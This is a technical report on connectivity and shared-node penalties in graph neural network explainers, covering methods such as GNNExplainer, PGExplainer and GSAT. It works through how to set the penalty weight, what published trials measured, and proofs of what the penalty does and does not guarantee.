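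Because the score comes from the network, restricting explanations to connected subgraphs is harmful only when the evidence is scattered, as with the two NO2 groups that *EiG-Search* describes. Suppose a network predicts a class only if two groups of two bonds each are present, with five bonds between them. The smallest connected subgraph that contains both groups has nine edges, and five of them are irrelevant. SubgraphX has to leave out one group or include the five irrelevant edges, which a reader would take for evidence. A soft penalty would discourage disconnected explanations but still allow them.

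*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) also restricts its candidates to connected subgraphs, and limits them to at most B edges. It measures their fidelity by combining Fid+ and Fid−. With B = 8, the search could not return any subgraph containing both groups.

### Scoring groups of edges together

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents SeeExplainer, which divides the graph into groups before scoring anything, to capture edges that act together. Each group, called a granular ball, is a set of nodes and the edges among them that SeeExplainer treats as one unit.

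To form the balls in a graph of n nodes, SeeExplainer picks the √n nodes of highest degree as centres and assigns the other nodes to them by breadth-first search. It then tries to split each ball around its two highest-degree nodes. The quality of a ball is its number of edges divided by its number of nodes, and SeeExplainer keeps a split if the qualities of the two halves add up to more than the quality of the whole. It repeats this until no ball splits. Next it removes each ball, and each edge between balls, and records how far the network's output falls. The explanation consists of everything whose removal lowers the output by more than removing a single edge does on average.

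The method forms the balls without using the network. A nitro group, taken as a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, has quality 2/3. Splitting off one oxygen lowers the total to 1/2, so the group stays whole. A ring of six carbons has quality 1, and splitting it into two chains of three raises the total to 4/3, so the ring breaks. The rule therefore keeps the group that Chen and colleagues use as their motivating example intact and splits the ring, regardless of which one the network relies on.

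The threshold also favours large balls, so a ball can pass it without the positive synergy among its edges that Chen and colleagues infer. If every edge contributes 0.02 to the output and no edges interact, the average is 0.02, but removing a ball of four edges lowers the output by at least 0.08, so the ball enters the explanation.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by subtracting Fid− from Fid+ and averaging the result over five sparsity levels. SeeExplainer came first on all ten datasets with both GNN architectures. On the mutagenicity molecules with one of the architectures, it scored 78.6%, ahead of EiG-Search at 55.6%. It scored 50.6% without the edges between balls and 47.1% without the balls. In 11 of the 20 cases, the full method scored higher than these two reduced versions combined, which fits the idea that the parts work together.

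Some of SeeExplainer's lead, however, may come from including more of the graph in its explanations. The method sets the size of its own explanations, and its score barely changes between sparsity levels. Larger explanations tend to do better on both halves of the fidelity score, and the result tables don't give explanation sizes. The comparison also omits SubgraphX, the most obvious rival.

### A connectivity loss on node assignments

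Yu, Xu and colleagues, in *Graph Information Bottleneck for Subgraph Recognition* (2021), train a classifier together with a module that selects a subgraph. The information bottleneck is the aim of keeping what predicts the label while discarding as much as possible of everything else. The module gives each node a probability of belonging to the selected subgraph. These probabilities form the first column of a matrix S, and one minus each probability forms the second. The connectivity loss is

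L_con = ‖Norm(SᵀAS) − I‖

where A is the adjacency matrix, Norm divides each row by its sum, I is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. With probabilities of 0 or 1, the first row of SᵀAS holds twice the number of edges inside the selection, followed by the number of edges that cross its boundary. The second row does the same for the unselected nodes. The loss is 0 when no edge crosses the boundary and 1 when every node has the probability 0.5, so it also encourages decisive assignments.

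This term measures how cleanly the selection separates from the rest of the graph, not whether the selection is connected. In a graph of two triangles joined by a path with ten nodes between them, selecting both triangles gives a loss of 0.25, even though they are disconnected from each other. Selecting three consecutive nodes in the middle of the path, which are connected, gives a higher loss of 0.48. In the five-node graph, the loss is 0.51 for the triangle and 0.85 for c, d and e. The term favours the triangle because only one edge leaves it, although the network in that example does not use the triangle. The classification loss has to outweigh this effect, just as it has to outweigh a shared-node penalty.

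### Making the selection part of the network

Serra and Niepert proposed L2XGNN in *Learning to Explain Graph Neural Networks* (2022) as a GNN with faithful explanations by design. A selector module takes the whole graph and scores its edges. An optimisation step then picks a high-scoring subgraph of limited size, which users can require to be connected. A second GNN, the predictor, passes messages only along the selected edges. Picking a subgraph is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so Serra and Niepert estimate one by comparing the subgraphs picked under slightly different scores. Any constraint on size or connectivity holds exactly, but users have to train a new model because L2XGNN cannot explain a network that is already in use.

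GSAT rests on the opposite view of structure. Miao, Liu and Li, who introduced it in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022), argue that limits on size and connectedness are assumptions about the relevant subgraph, and that they bias the explanation when they are wrong. GSAT uses noise instead. During training it keeps each edge with a learned probability p, and adds to the loss

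λ Σ [p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))]

where r is a preset probability. An edge at p = r costs nothing. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, an edge at 1 costs 0.36 and an edge at 0 costs 1.20. An irrelevant edge can rest at 0.7 and drop out in three draws out of ten without hurting the prediction. An edge that the predictor needs is worth the 0.36 that it takes to keep it in every draw. The cost of an edge doesn't depend on its neighbours, so two separate NO2 groups cost the same as two that touch.

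GSAT thus no longer assumes that explanations are connected, but its loss still favours small ones. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) consider selectors whose edge scores have all settled at r or 1. The added term then equals λ log(1/r) times the number of edges scored 1, so it penalises larger explanations. They prove that, if the predictor labels every subgraph correctly, GSAT and several similar models minimise their loss by selecting the smallest subgraph that preserves the label.

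The smallest sufficient subgraph is a good target if the label depends on the presence of a motif, because the subgraph is then the motif and adding other parts of the graph back cannot change the prediction. It is a poor target otherwise. For example, if the label is "contains at least one edge", any single edge of a large graph is a smallest explanation, but removing it does not change the prediction. Its necessity is therefore 0, and so is the paper's faithfulness score, which is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

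Experiments also support the objection to tight size limits, which can damage both the prediction and its explanation. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained SMGNN, a self-explainable GNN with a size term, on synthetic graphs that each contain one of two planted motifs. It then ran the model again on its own explanation and compared the two masks. Under a weak size term, the motif edges kept their values and only some of the other edges changed. As the size term grew, changes in the motif edges' values increasingly tracked changes in the surrounding edges. Accuracy was about 95% to 97% under weak size terms, but fell to 93% at a weight of 0.5 and 81% at a weight of 1.

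### The selector can pass on the answer

"Faithful by design" is true only of the predictor. The selected edges are sufficient for its output because it receives nothing else. But the selector has already processed the whole graph, so its choice of edges can encode information about the rest of the graph.

Suppose a model has to decide whether node e holds a 1, using two connected edges of the toy graph. The selector reads e's number and returns a–b and b–c if it is 1, and a–c and b–c otherwise. The predictor counts the selected edges at c and answers yes if there is one and no if there are two. The model is always right, and both selections are connected, but neither contains e. Requiring connectedness does little to stop the selector from passing the answer through its choice of edges, because six of the ten possible pairs of edges are connected and a yes-or-no answer needs only two pairs.

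Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, prove that such codes can be optimal solutions for five self-explainable models, including GSAT and SMGNN. In their example dataset, each graph contains red and blue nodes plus one isolated green node and one isolated violet node. The label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red ones. The selector counts the red and blue nodes and returns the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The predictor then maps that node to a label. Because every graph contains both the green and violet nodes, they provide information about the label only through the selector's choice.

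The proof assumes that the selector's scores are at their extremes and that it selects at least one node. The code then gets every label right with a single selected node, and no permitted selection has a lower size penalty. If GSAT scores nodes instead of edges, with r = 0.7 and λ = 1, the penalty is 0.36 for a one-node code and 1.78 for a five-node house motif. The size term, meant to keep explanations concise, therefore favours the code over the motif. Azzolin and colleagues extend the result to codes made of whole subgraphs, which do at least as well as the true explanation as long as they are no larger. The earlier result about smallest label-preserving subgraphs avoided this problem by assuming a predictor that does not rely on such codes.

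To test whether real models can learn such codes, the researchers trained three architectures with an extra loss that rewards a prescribed, irrelevant explanation for each class. On handwritten digits converted into graphs, the prescribed nodes were background pixels. On the mutagenicity molecules they were hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other, and on short texts they were a comma and a full stop added to every graph. The explanations matched the prescription with an F1 score of at least 92% in 11 of 12 cases, and the models were about as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, or more accurate. In a further test, the explanations closely matched human annotations while the models also relied on attributes that the explanations left out.

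Azzolin and colleagues then tested whether the usual faithfulness scores reject these known-bad explanations. They used up to 50 altered graphs per explanation for each score. For sufficiency scores, they rejected an explanation if any alteration outside it changed the prediction or made it highly uncertain. For necessity scores such as Fid+, they rejected an explanation if altering it left the prediction unchanged. The table gives the results for GSAT. "Suf" replaces everything outside the explanation with material from another graph, and the last column shows their own Extension Sufficiency Test (EST).

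| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, prescribed explanations | Rejected by Fid− | Rejected by Fid+ | Rejected by Suf | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | 100.0% | 99.1% | 12% | 15% | 3% | 49% |
| Digits | 94.7% | 93.8% | 65% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| Molecules | 80.6% | 79.6% | 21% | 5% | 99% | 94% |
| Short texts | 84.0% | 82.6% | 51% | 19% | 7% | 62% |

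Every explanation in this test is bad, so an ideal score would reject all of them. Suf rejects nearly all of them on two datasets and almost none on the other two. This fits the finding in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) that faithfulness scores are not interchangeable.

EST looks at graphs G′ that lie between the explanation R and the full graph G:

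EST(R, G) = max d(model(G), model(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d measures the difference between two outputs, and "model" means the selector and predictor together. Rerunning the selector is essential because the predictor alone would return the same answer for the same code. Suppose a graph has 12 blue and 10 red nodes, so the selector returns the violet node. Deleting three blue nodes leaves the explanation in place, but with 9 blue nodes and 10 red, the selector now returns the green node, which flips the prediction. A test that only deletes edges would never detect this, because deleting edges doesn't change the counts.

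Checking every G′ is infeasible, so Azzolin and colleagues sample them. With 50 samples, EST still misses about half of the bad explanations on the coloured-node graphs. Taking more samples raises its rejection rate to about 65%, while the alternatives either do not improve or level off near 17%.

Codes also appeared without the extra loss, in models the researchers had tuned for sparse explanations. SMGNN classified the digits with 86.8% accuracy while marking background pixels, and EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the same data, GSAT marked the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. Training can therefore produce the codes the theorem describes but does not always do so. A fixed limit on explanation size does not prevent the problem either. The theorem covers neither L2XGNN nor DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes. Yet when Azzolin and colleagues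 cut DIR's share from 50% to 1% on the coloured-node graphs, its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, and it marked green and violet nodes.

One remedy proposed in research on text classifiers is to train an adversary to predict the label from whatever the selector leaves out. This encourages the selector to include all the useful evidence, but it may also include redundant and spuriously correlated material. Azzolin and colleagues doubt that this remedy is enough, because DIR uses a similar safeguard.

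EST makes errors in both directions. It can reject a faithful explanation because the model reacts to a G′ unlike anything in its training data, a risk that Azzolin and colleagues accept to miss fewer bad explanations. It also cannot detect irrelevant material included with the relevant part. If the explanation is the whole graph, G′ can only be the whole graph too, and the score is always 0. On the short texts, an ordinarily trained GSAT marked every node, so EST rejected none of its explanations.

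## Setting the penalty weight, and what published trials measured

A shared-node penalty requires only one more number, the penalty weight λ, whereas most built-in constraints require a new explainer or a new network. Choosing λ is difficult because the best mask can change abruptly as λ grows, even though the fit to the prediction stays exactly the same.

### Three edges, then six

Suppose a network predicts a class with probability 0.88 if the graph contains a triangle and 0.12 if it doesn't. The graph to explain consists of a triangle u, v, w and three more edges from u to the leaf nodes x, y and z. These leaf edges don't affect the prediction. The size term adds 0.05 per edge, the weight that Luo and colleagues used, and the penalty is the unweighted squared difference. For hard masks, this penalty counts the disagreeing pairs, meaning pairs of touching edges of which the mask includes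 one and omits the other.

Five edges meet at u and form 10 pairs, while v and w have one pair each. A mask with only the triangle has 2 × 3 = 6 disagreeing pairs, all at u, and a mask with the whole graph has none. The table compares the masks that contain the triangle and leaves out the fit term, which is 0.13 for all of them.

| Leaf edges in the mask | Size cost | Disagreeing pairs | Total at λ = 0.02 | Total at λ = 0.03 |
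|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 6 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 6 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The triangle is the best mask at λ = 0.02, and the whole graph is the best at λ = 0.03. They tie at 0.025, where six disagreements are penalised as much as three unneeded edges. The masks in between are never best. Adding the first leaf edge removes two disagreements with the triangle but creates two with the other leaf edges, so it adds a penalty of 0.05 without reducing the number of disagreements. Adding the last leaf edge removes four disagreements.

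Above the threshold, the explanation contains every edge, so it explains nothing. The fit term is still 0.13 and the penalty has fallen from 6 to 0, so the result looks like a success to anyone who doesn't check the explanation's size.

The penalty can also remove an explanation entirely, because the empty mask has no disagreeing pairs either. In this example, the empty mask loses the prediction, which adds 2.0 to the fit term. If losing the triangle added only 0.2, the triangle would still be the best mask at λ = 0, but the empty mask would be best above λ = 0.008.

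In larger graphs, unneeded edges enter the mask in blocks. If a chain of ten edges replaces each leaf edge, the mask grows in two jumps as λ rises. At λ = 0.05, it gains the first edge of every chain, because this moves its boundary from u, where it splits six pairs, to three chain nodes, where it splits one pair each. At λ = 0.45, it gains the rest of all three chains.

### What moves the threshold

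With leaf edges alone, the threshold is half the size weight α, however many leaf edges there are. Including n of them adds a penalty of αn, while omitting them adds 2nλ because each one disagrees with two triangle edges. A value of λ is therefore hard to interpret without the size weight. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for GNNs, GNNExplainer's default size weight is 0.005, according to *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, so the threshold would be 0.0025.

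Normalising by degree makes the threshold depend on how many unneeded edges the mask would have to take in:

| Weight per pair at a node of degree d | Threshold, 3 leaf edges | Threshold, 98 leaf edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1/(d − 1) | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 2/(d(d − 1)), the average over the node's pairs | 0.25 | 124 |

Without normalisation, a λ just above 0.025 adds the unneeded edges to the explanation, whether there are three or 98. With the weight 1/(d − 1), the penalty for omitting them never exceeds 2λ, while the size penalty for including them keeps growing with their number. Averaging over the node's pairs instead raises the threshold from 0.025 to 0.25 in the original example, but almost removes the penalty at a hub.

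The appropriate λ also depends on the penalty formula. If the penalty is cross-entropy and the mask values stay between 0.01 and 0.99, a disagreeing pair adds 4.56 to the penalty instead of about 1, and the unweighted threshold falls to 0.005. A λ copied from one implementation to another can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### How the three terms act during descent

These thresholds come from comparing finished masks. But an explainer reaches its mask by gradient descent on soft values, and the optimisation path can determine which mask it reaches.

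The size term has the simplest effect. Its slope is α at every mask value, so an edge's mask value keeps rising only if raising it improves the fit at a rate above α. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* demonstrates this on a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, in graphs where almost all nodes are grey. Edges to grey neighbours barely affect the output, so without a size term their mask values would have stayed near their starting values. With a size weight of 0.001, GNNExplainer drove them to 0. Keeping every edge with a gradient above 0.001 produced nearly the same masks as GNNExplainer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998.

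As noted earlier, the first gradient step decides whether the entropy term pushes an edge towards 0 or 1. For an edge e, the direction of that step depends on the sign of

∂(fit)/∂m(e) + α

If this sum has the same sign at every mask value, the entropy term changes only the speed of the descent. In the edge-gradient paper's formulation, the explainer averages the entropy over all edges but sums the size, so their balance depends on the size of the graph. With an entropy weight of 1 and a size weight of 0.005, the two slopes are equal for an edge with a mask value of 0.1 in a graph with about 440 edges. In smaller graphs, the entropy slope is larger.

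Like the entropy term, a shared-node penalty has no slope when all mask values are 0.5, whether it uses the squared difference, the divergence or the cross-entropy. The first step therefore depends only on the fit and the size term. In the triangle example, this step raises the mask values of the triangle edges and lowers those of the leaf edges. The penalty then starts to pull the leaf values back up, but by then the entropy term is pushing them down.

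The λ needed to make the leaf edges rise again depends on how far descent has gone. With the squared penalty and an entropy weight of 1 per edge, any λ above 0.14 is enough when the triangle edges have reached 0.9 and the leaf edges have fallen to 0.45. Once the triangle edges are at 1 and the leaf edges at 0.05, λ must exceed 0.79. Descent can therefore return the triangle at values of λ far above 0.025, even though the whole graph would have a lower loss. This helps here, but a sweep over λ may partly measure the effects of the entropy term and the starting values.

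Without an entropy term the leaf edges rise gradually. As long as the fit holds the triangle edges at 1, the leaf edges settle at

m = 1 − α/(4λ)

once λ exceeds α/4. With α = 0.05, this gives 0.5 at λ = 0.025, 0.75 at λ = 0.05 and 0.95 at λ = 0.25. A cutoff of 0.5 turns the gradual rise back into a jump, because all three leaf edges cross it together at λ = 0.025.

The early commitment to a direction is riskier for whole-graph predictions than for node labels. The edge-gradient paper varied the mask values of trained networks between 1 and 0 and recorded which edges' gradients changed sign. Few did for node labels, but almost all did for whole-graph predictions, so an edge that looks useful at a mask value of 0.5 may look harmful at 0.9. A strong entropy term, or a cross-entropy penalty, which contains copies of that term, can then lock in a choice that the later gradient would have reversed.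 This is a good reason not to reuse a λ tuned on node labels for whole-graph predictions.

### Running the sweep

These effects suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the size and entropy weights at values that give a usable mask without the penalty, and don't change them during the sweep. Changing the size weight moves the threshold.
2. Fit the masks with λ = 0. If the marked edges are already easy to read, there is no need for a penalty.
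3. Weight the pairs at each node by 1/(d − 1), and apply the penalty to the edge probabilities instead of noisy draws.
4. Raise λ from about a tenth of the size weight, doubling or tripling it each time. Start every run from the same initial values instead of from the previous mask, and repeat the sweep with a few different random starts.
5. At each step, record the fit term, the sum of the mask values, and the penalty before multiplying it by λ. Record all three again after applying the cutoff, since a soft mask can hide a jump.
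6. Recompute the total loss of every mask under every λ in the sweep. If a mask from another run has a lower loss than the one that descent returned, descent missed it.
7. Choose the smallest λ that reduces the penalty noticeably, and stay below the first jump in size or clear rise in the fit term.

Sometimes no value passes the last step. In the triangle example, the mask with six disagreeing pairs is already correct and connected. The penalty stays at 6 until the mask covers the whole graph, so the right choice is λ = 0.

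In practice, users tune λ on many predictions at once, and averages hide jumps in the size of individual masks. If a tenth of the masks suddenly cover their whole graph, the mean size rises only a little. The distribution of sizes, or a count of the graphs in which the mask has more than doubled, shows these jumps better. GNNExplainer needs a new fit for every prediction and every λ, while PGExplainer needs one retraining per λ and then uses that λ for all its explanations. With either method, users should choose λ on different predictions from those on which they report results.

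Accuracy against an annotated motif is a poor guide for choosing λ. The usual score is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen motif edge has a higher mask value than a randomly chosen other edge. AUC depends only on the ranking, so it is still perfect with the triangle edges at 1 and the leaf edges at 0.95, although the mask marks almost everything. Tuning on AUC also favours masks that agree with the annotation, and this agreement measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

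### What the trials measured

Published trials offer little help in choosing λ. Luo and colleagues left the penalty out of their main experiments to keep the comparison with GNNExplainer fair. In an appendix, they measured how AUC changes with the size and entropy weights. PGExplainer did well without either term on every synthetic dataset except BA-Community, where the entropy term was important. Further regularisation therefore had little room to improve results on most of these benchmarks.

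Luo and colleagues tested the connectivity term on a noisy version of BA-Shapes, a benchmark that attaches 80 five-node houses to a random graph of 300 nodes. They added one random edge for every five nodes, varied λ from 0 to 10, and published pictures of the explanation for a single instance. PGExplainer already selected edges inside motifs without the term, and with it the explanation tended to be a connected subgraph. The paper reports neither an AUC nor a fidelity score for this experiment.

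Pictures can also hide the main risk, which is that the mask spreads over the whole neighbourhood. In their main comparison, Luo and colleagues drew only as many top-ranked edges as the motif contains. If they did the same here, a mask that had spread would look no larger than one that had not. The range up to 10 is also hard to interpret because they don't specify how they summed over pairs. With an unweighted sum of cross-entropies, 10 is more than a thousand times the threshold in the triangle example.

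GNNInterpreter generates a graph typical of a class. Wang and Shen chose its weights by grid search for 17 classes in six datasets, and published them. The weight of the connectivity incentive is 0 for six classes and between 1 and 100 for the other eleven. The six are two versions of the house motif, the wheel, the grid, the star and the class of graphs with cycles. These are all connected shapes, for which such an incentive should be most appropriate. Perhaps the network's own score was enough to produce a connected graph for these classes. The weights of the other terms also varied (the one on the edge budget from 1 to 10,000), so the published weights don't isolate the effect of connectivity.

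GNNInterpreter's ablation removes a different term, the one that keeps the generated graph's representation close to the average for its class. Without this term, the graph generated for the mutagenic class got a much higher score from the network but no longer contained the NO2 group. A regulariser can therefore change what an explanation depicts, and the network's score alone is not enough to judge whether the change is an improvement. Wang and Shen report no such comparison for the connectivity incentive.

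*Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* adapts PGExplainer to networks that split each graph into many subgraphs before processing it. The study dropped the connectivity term because the explanations did not seem to need it, but reports no comparison with and without it. It also dropped the entropy term because it used hard masks during training.

That observation may not generalise, given the study's other results. The study tested eight configurations on each of two datasets. On a synthetic dataset with house and ring motifs, three configurations reached an AUC of 0.99. On the mutagenicity molecules, AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.90, and two configurations marked 59% and 68% of all edges on average. Masks that large are likely to be connected with or without a penalty. The method also adds up the masks from all subgraphs and rescales the total. This favours edges that score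 highly in many subgraphs, and may itself reduce scatter.

The software defaults documented in these sources also omit the penalty. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* describes GNNExplainer in PyTorch Geometric as using only a size term and an entropy term, with an entropy weight of 1. The DGL setting that supposedly controls connectivity multiplies an entropy. The same confusion may appear in the edge-gradient paper. Its experiment with red and blue neighbours sets the entropy weight to 0 on the grounds that all explanations will be connected, which would be a reason to drop a shared-node penalty but not an entropy term.

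Wang and colleagues did measure an effect in an ablation of DyExplainer, the method for graphs that change over time. They trained it on Bitcoin-Alpha, a network of who trusts whom among traders, and removed one component at a time. Removing the consistency term, which compares the attention values of connected nodes, worsened the results much more than removing the corresponding term for successive points in time. They don't name the measure when discussing this result, but they conclude that the graph's structure influences "the prediction outcome" more than its history does, so the measure is probably the accuracy of link prediction and not fidelity.

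If so, the ablation shows that the term helped DyExplainer learn. The network and its explanation train together, so removing the term produces a different network. Removing a regulariser can also change the weight on prediction, because the loss sets that weight to one minus the two regularisation weights. Wang and colleagues measured fidelity separately, as the change in predicted probability when only the top-ranked edges remain. The complete DyExplainer did better on this measure than GNNExplainer and a gradient method on all three datasets they used, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the consistency term.

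Only one of these trials measured fidelity with and without a regulariser, and that regulariser works in the opposite direction from a shared-node penalty. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) studied teams of three to five simulated agents that exchange messages through a GNN. The tasks were to navigate without seeing each other, pass through a narrow gap in formation, and find a landmark. Each agent assigns attention weights to incoming messages, and the regulariser penalises the entropy of these weights during training.

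In a team of five, each agent spreads its attention over five sources, including itself. Equal weights of 0.2 give the highest possible entropy, 1.61, and would incur no shared-node penalty. Putting all the weight on one source reduces the entropy to zero but creates four disagreeing pairs. The entropy term therefore pushes apart the weights of edges that meet at a node, which a shared-node penalty would discourage. Kailas and colleagues prove that lower attention entropy increases the disparity between the subgraph selected by attention and the rest of the graph.

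They scored three explainers on Fid+, Fid−, the difference between the two, and how far the output on the explanation diverges from the output on the full graph. The effect differed between explainers. Attention Explainer, which returns the attention weights as the mask, became the best of the three on all tasks. GNNExplainer and GraphMask, which searches for the smallest set of edges that keeps the output close to the original, tended to improve on at least one measure. The agents performed their tasks about as well as before.

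Attention Explainer could benefit most from the new term, because its mask consists of the attention weights that the term makes more uneven. Once a few edges carry nearly all the attention, removing the others has little effect on the model's output. The other two explainers still have to find those edges by optimisation.

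## What the penalty guarantees and what it cannot

Although published trials give little evidence about how a shared-node penalty affects an explanation, some of its effects follow from the form of the loss. The penalty guarantees three properties for every network and every graph, provided that the explainer finds the mask with the lowest loss, but it does not guarantee that the explanation is connected or faithful.

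### Three results for the best mask

Luo and colleagues proposed the penalty without proving anything about it. The proofs below were derived for this report, but they use an argument that is standard for any loss with an added penalty.

Let F(m) be the explainer's loss without the penalty. It contains the fit, size and entropy terms. Let R(m) ≥ 0 be the penalty. For a given λ, let m_λ minimise F + λR over all masks, and let m₀ minimise F alone.

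The first result is that raising λ never raises the penalty. Take two values λ₁ < λ₂ with best masks m₁ and m₂. Each mask is at least as good as the other under its own λ:

F(m₁) + λ₁R(m₁) ≤ F(m₂) + λ₁R(m₂)

F(m₂) + λ₂R(m₂) ≤ F(m₁) + λ₂R(m₁)

Adding the two lines cancels F and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(R(m₂) − R(m₁)) ≤ 0. Because λ₂ > λ₁, this means R(m₂) ≤ R(m₁). Putting this into the first line gives F(m₁) ≤ F(m₂), so F, the rest of the loss, never decreases as λ grows.

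It can only worsen by a limited amount, however. Since m_λ is at least as good as m₀ at weight λ,

F(m_λ) − F(m₀) ≤ λ(R(m₀) − R(m_λ)) ≤ λR(m₀)

In the previous section's example of a triangle with three leaf edges, m₀ is the triangle, with a penalty of 6, so the bound at λ = 0.03 is 0.18. The best mask at that λ is the whole graph. It raises F by 0.15, the size cost of three more edges, so the bound holds even though the mask marks every edge.

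The third result concerns how a very small λ breaks ties when several masks minimise F. Let m₀ now be one with the smallest penalty among them. The bound forces F(m_λ) towards F(m₀) as λ goes to zero. Because F(m_λ) cannot be below F(m₀), the penalty of m_λ cannot exceed R(m₀). If F and R are continuous, any mask that m_λ approaches as λ goes to zero also minimises F and has a penalty no greater than R(m₀), so it is a smoothest mask among the minimisers.

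But the tie-break depends on the surrounding edges. In the version of the five-node graph with two marked nodes, c receives the same signal along two paths, and the size term favours keeping only one. Suppose the middle node of the second path also has two leaf edges that carry no signal. Keeping only the first path gives three disagreeing pairs, all at c, while keeping only the second gives seven, because both of its edges also disagree with both leaf edges. With any small λ, the explanation keeps the first path, although the network uses both in the same way.

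### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to F as a whole, so the fit can worsen by more than λR(m₀) if the size term improves. In the variant of the triangle example where losing the triangle adds only 0.2 to the fit term, the best mask at λ = 0.01 is empty and so gives no explanation. The fit worsens by 0.2 and the size term falls by 0.15, so F rises by 0.05, which is within the bound of 0.06.

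The fit term in GNNExplainer's objective also rewards a high output probability regardless of the original one, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models*. If the network gave its predicted class a probability of 0.60 on the full graph and gives it 0.99 on the masked one, the fit term falls from 0.51 to 0.01. This counts as an improvement even though the mask misrepresents how confident the network was.

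With cross-entropy, the bound can be too loose to be useful. R(m₀) is infinite if m₀ is a hard mask with any disagreeing pair. Restricting the triangle mask's values to between 0.01 and 0.99 lowers R(m₀) to about 28, which gives a bound of 0.83 at λ = 0.03. If the fit term rose by that full amount, the probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.38.

PGExplainer produces all its masks with one small network, so the proofs apply to its loss summed over the training graphs. The fit on a single graph can worsen by more than λ times that graph's penalty if other graphs gain.

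Finally, the proofs assume only that R is non-negative and, for the third result, continuous. A penalty that tied together edges with neighbouring positions in an alphabetical list would have the same three guarantees. The guarantees hold for penalised losses in general, so they don't support the idea that edges sharing a node belong together.

### Cutoffs and local minima

All three results concern the mask that minimises the loss. Users mostly see a different mask, the one gradient descent produces, usually with a cutoff applied.

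The bound can fail completely after a cutoff is applied, and the penalty can make this more likely. Suppose a node has ten neighbours that each send it a 1, and the network predicts its class with probability σ(h − 2), where h is the sum of the masked messages. With a size weight of 0.05 and no entropy term, F is lowest whenever the ten mask values add up to 4.94. One such mask has five edges at 0.99 and the rest at 0. Another has every edge at 0.494. Its penalty is zero, so it is the best mask for every λ above 0. Both masks give a predicted probability of 0.95. A cutoff of 0.5 barely changes the first mask but removes every edge of the second, which lowers its predicted probability to 0.12.

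Wang and colleagues measured how a cutoff affects GNNExplainer's explanations without a shared-node penalty. They changed edge weights at random by up to 0.5 and compared the change in the network's output with the change the explanation predicts. On Cora, a network of citations between papers, the mean squared discrepancy was 0.09 with the soft mask and 3.81 after removing edges below 0.5. They conclude that low-scoring edges are not noise. On BA-Shapes, the cutoff made almost no difference (0.28 against 0.26), so testing on that benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

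The proof can fail if optimisation stops at a local minimum, because its first step assumes that m_λ has a loss no higher than m₀'s. In the original five-node graph, the signal reaching c is the product m(c–d) × m(d–e). If both values are near 0, raising either one alone barely changes the signal, while the size term pushes both down, so the empty mask is a local minimum. With a size weight of 0.05, F is 2.13 for the empty mask and 0.23 for the correct path, whereas the bound at λ = 0.03 would allow a rise of only 0.06. Starting values near 0.5 avoid this local minimum in such a small graph, but the risk is greater for longer paths because they multiply more mask values.

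The bound holds even if the returned mask is not a global minimum, as long as its total loss is no higher than that of a reference mask fitted at λ = 0. Anyone with both masks can check this. The guarantee is then relative to the reference mask, which may itself be a poor local minimum. For a mask with a cutoff applied, it is simpler to run the network on it and compute F directly.

### Smooth masks need not be connected

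In a path whose edges are numbered 1 to 8 in order, only consecutive edges touch. The mask {3, 4, 5, 6} is connected, while {1, 2, 7, 8} is in two pieces. Both masks have the same two disagreeing pairs, (2, 3) and (6, 7), as well as four edges and zero entropy, so the regularisers cannot distinguish them, even in combination.

For hard masks, the squared penalty counts the pairs of touching edges in which one edge is marked and the other is not. On a path, this discourages fragments, since each extra piece in the interior adds two pairs. A piece at the end of the path adds only one, which is why {1, 2, 7, 8} scores as well as the connected mask. On other graphs, the penalty can be a poor guide to the number of pieces. One marked edge at a node of degree 10 touches nine unmarked edges, so without degree weights its penalty is larger than that of four separate pieces in the interior of a long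 path, which is eight.

Each of the two masks on the path marks exactly the edges that the other leaves out, so they are also complements. Replacing every value m with 1 − m leaves the penalty unchanged, because p − q only changes sign, and the cross-entropy and the divergence only swap their two terms. Both masks therefore have the same penalty, so we cannot use it to tell which side of the boundary mattered to the network. The size term is lower for the side with fewer edges, but that is not evidence that this side mattered.

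Raising λ doesn't help, because a perfectly smooth mask contains no information. If the squared penalty or the divergence is zero, every pair of touching edges has equal values. In a connected graph, a chain of touching edges links any two edges, so all values are equal. (With cross-entropy, they must also all be 0 or all be 1.) The best mask approaches this state as λ grows. Comparing m_λ with a constant mask c, whose squared penalty is zero, gives

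R(m_λ) ≤ (F(c) − F(m₀))/λ

In the triangle example, marking every edge gives F(c) = 0.43, while F(m₀) = 0.28. At λ = 0.03 the right-hand side is 5, which already rules out the triangle because it has six disagreeing pairs.

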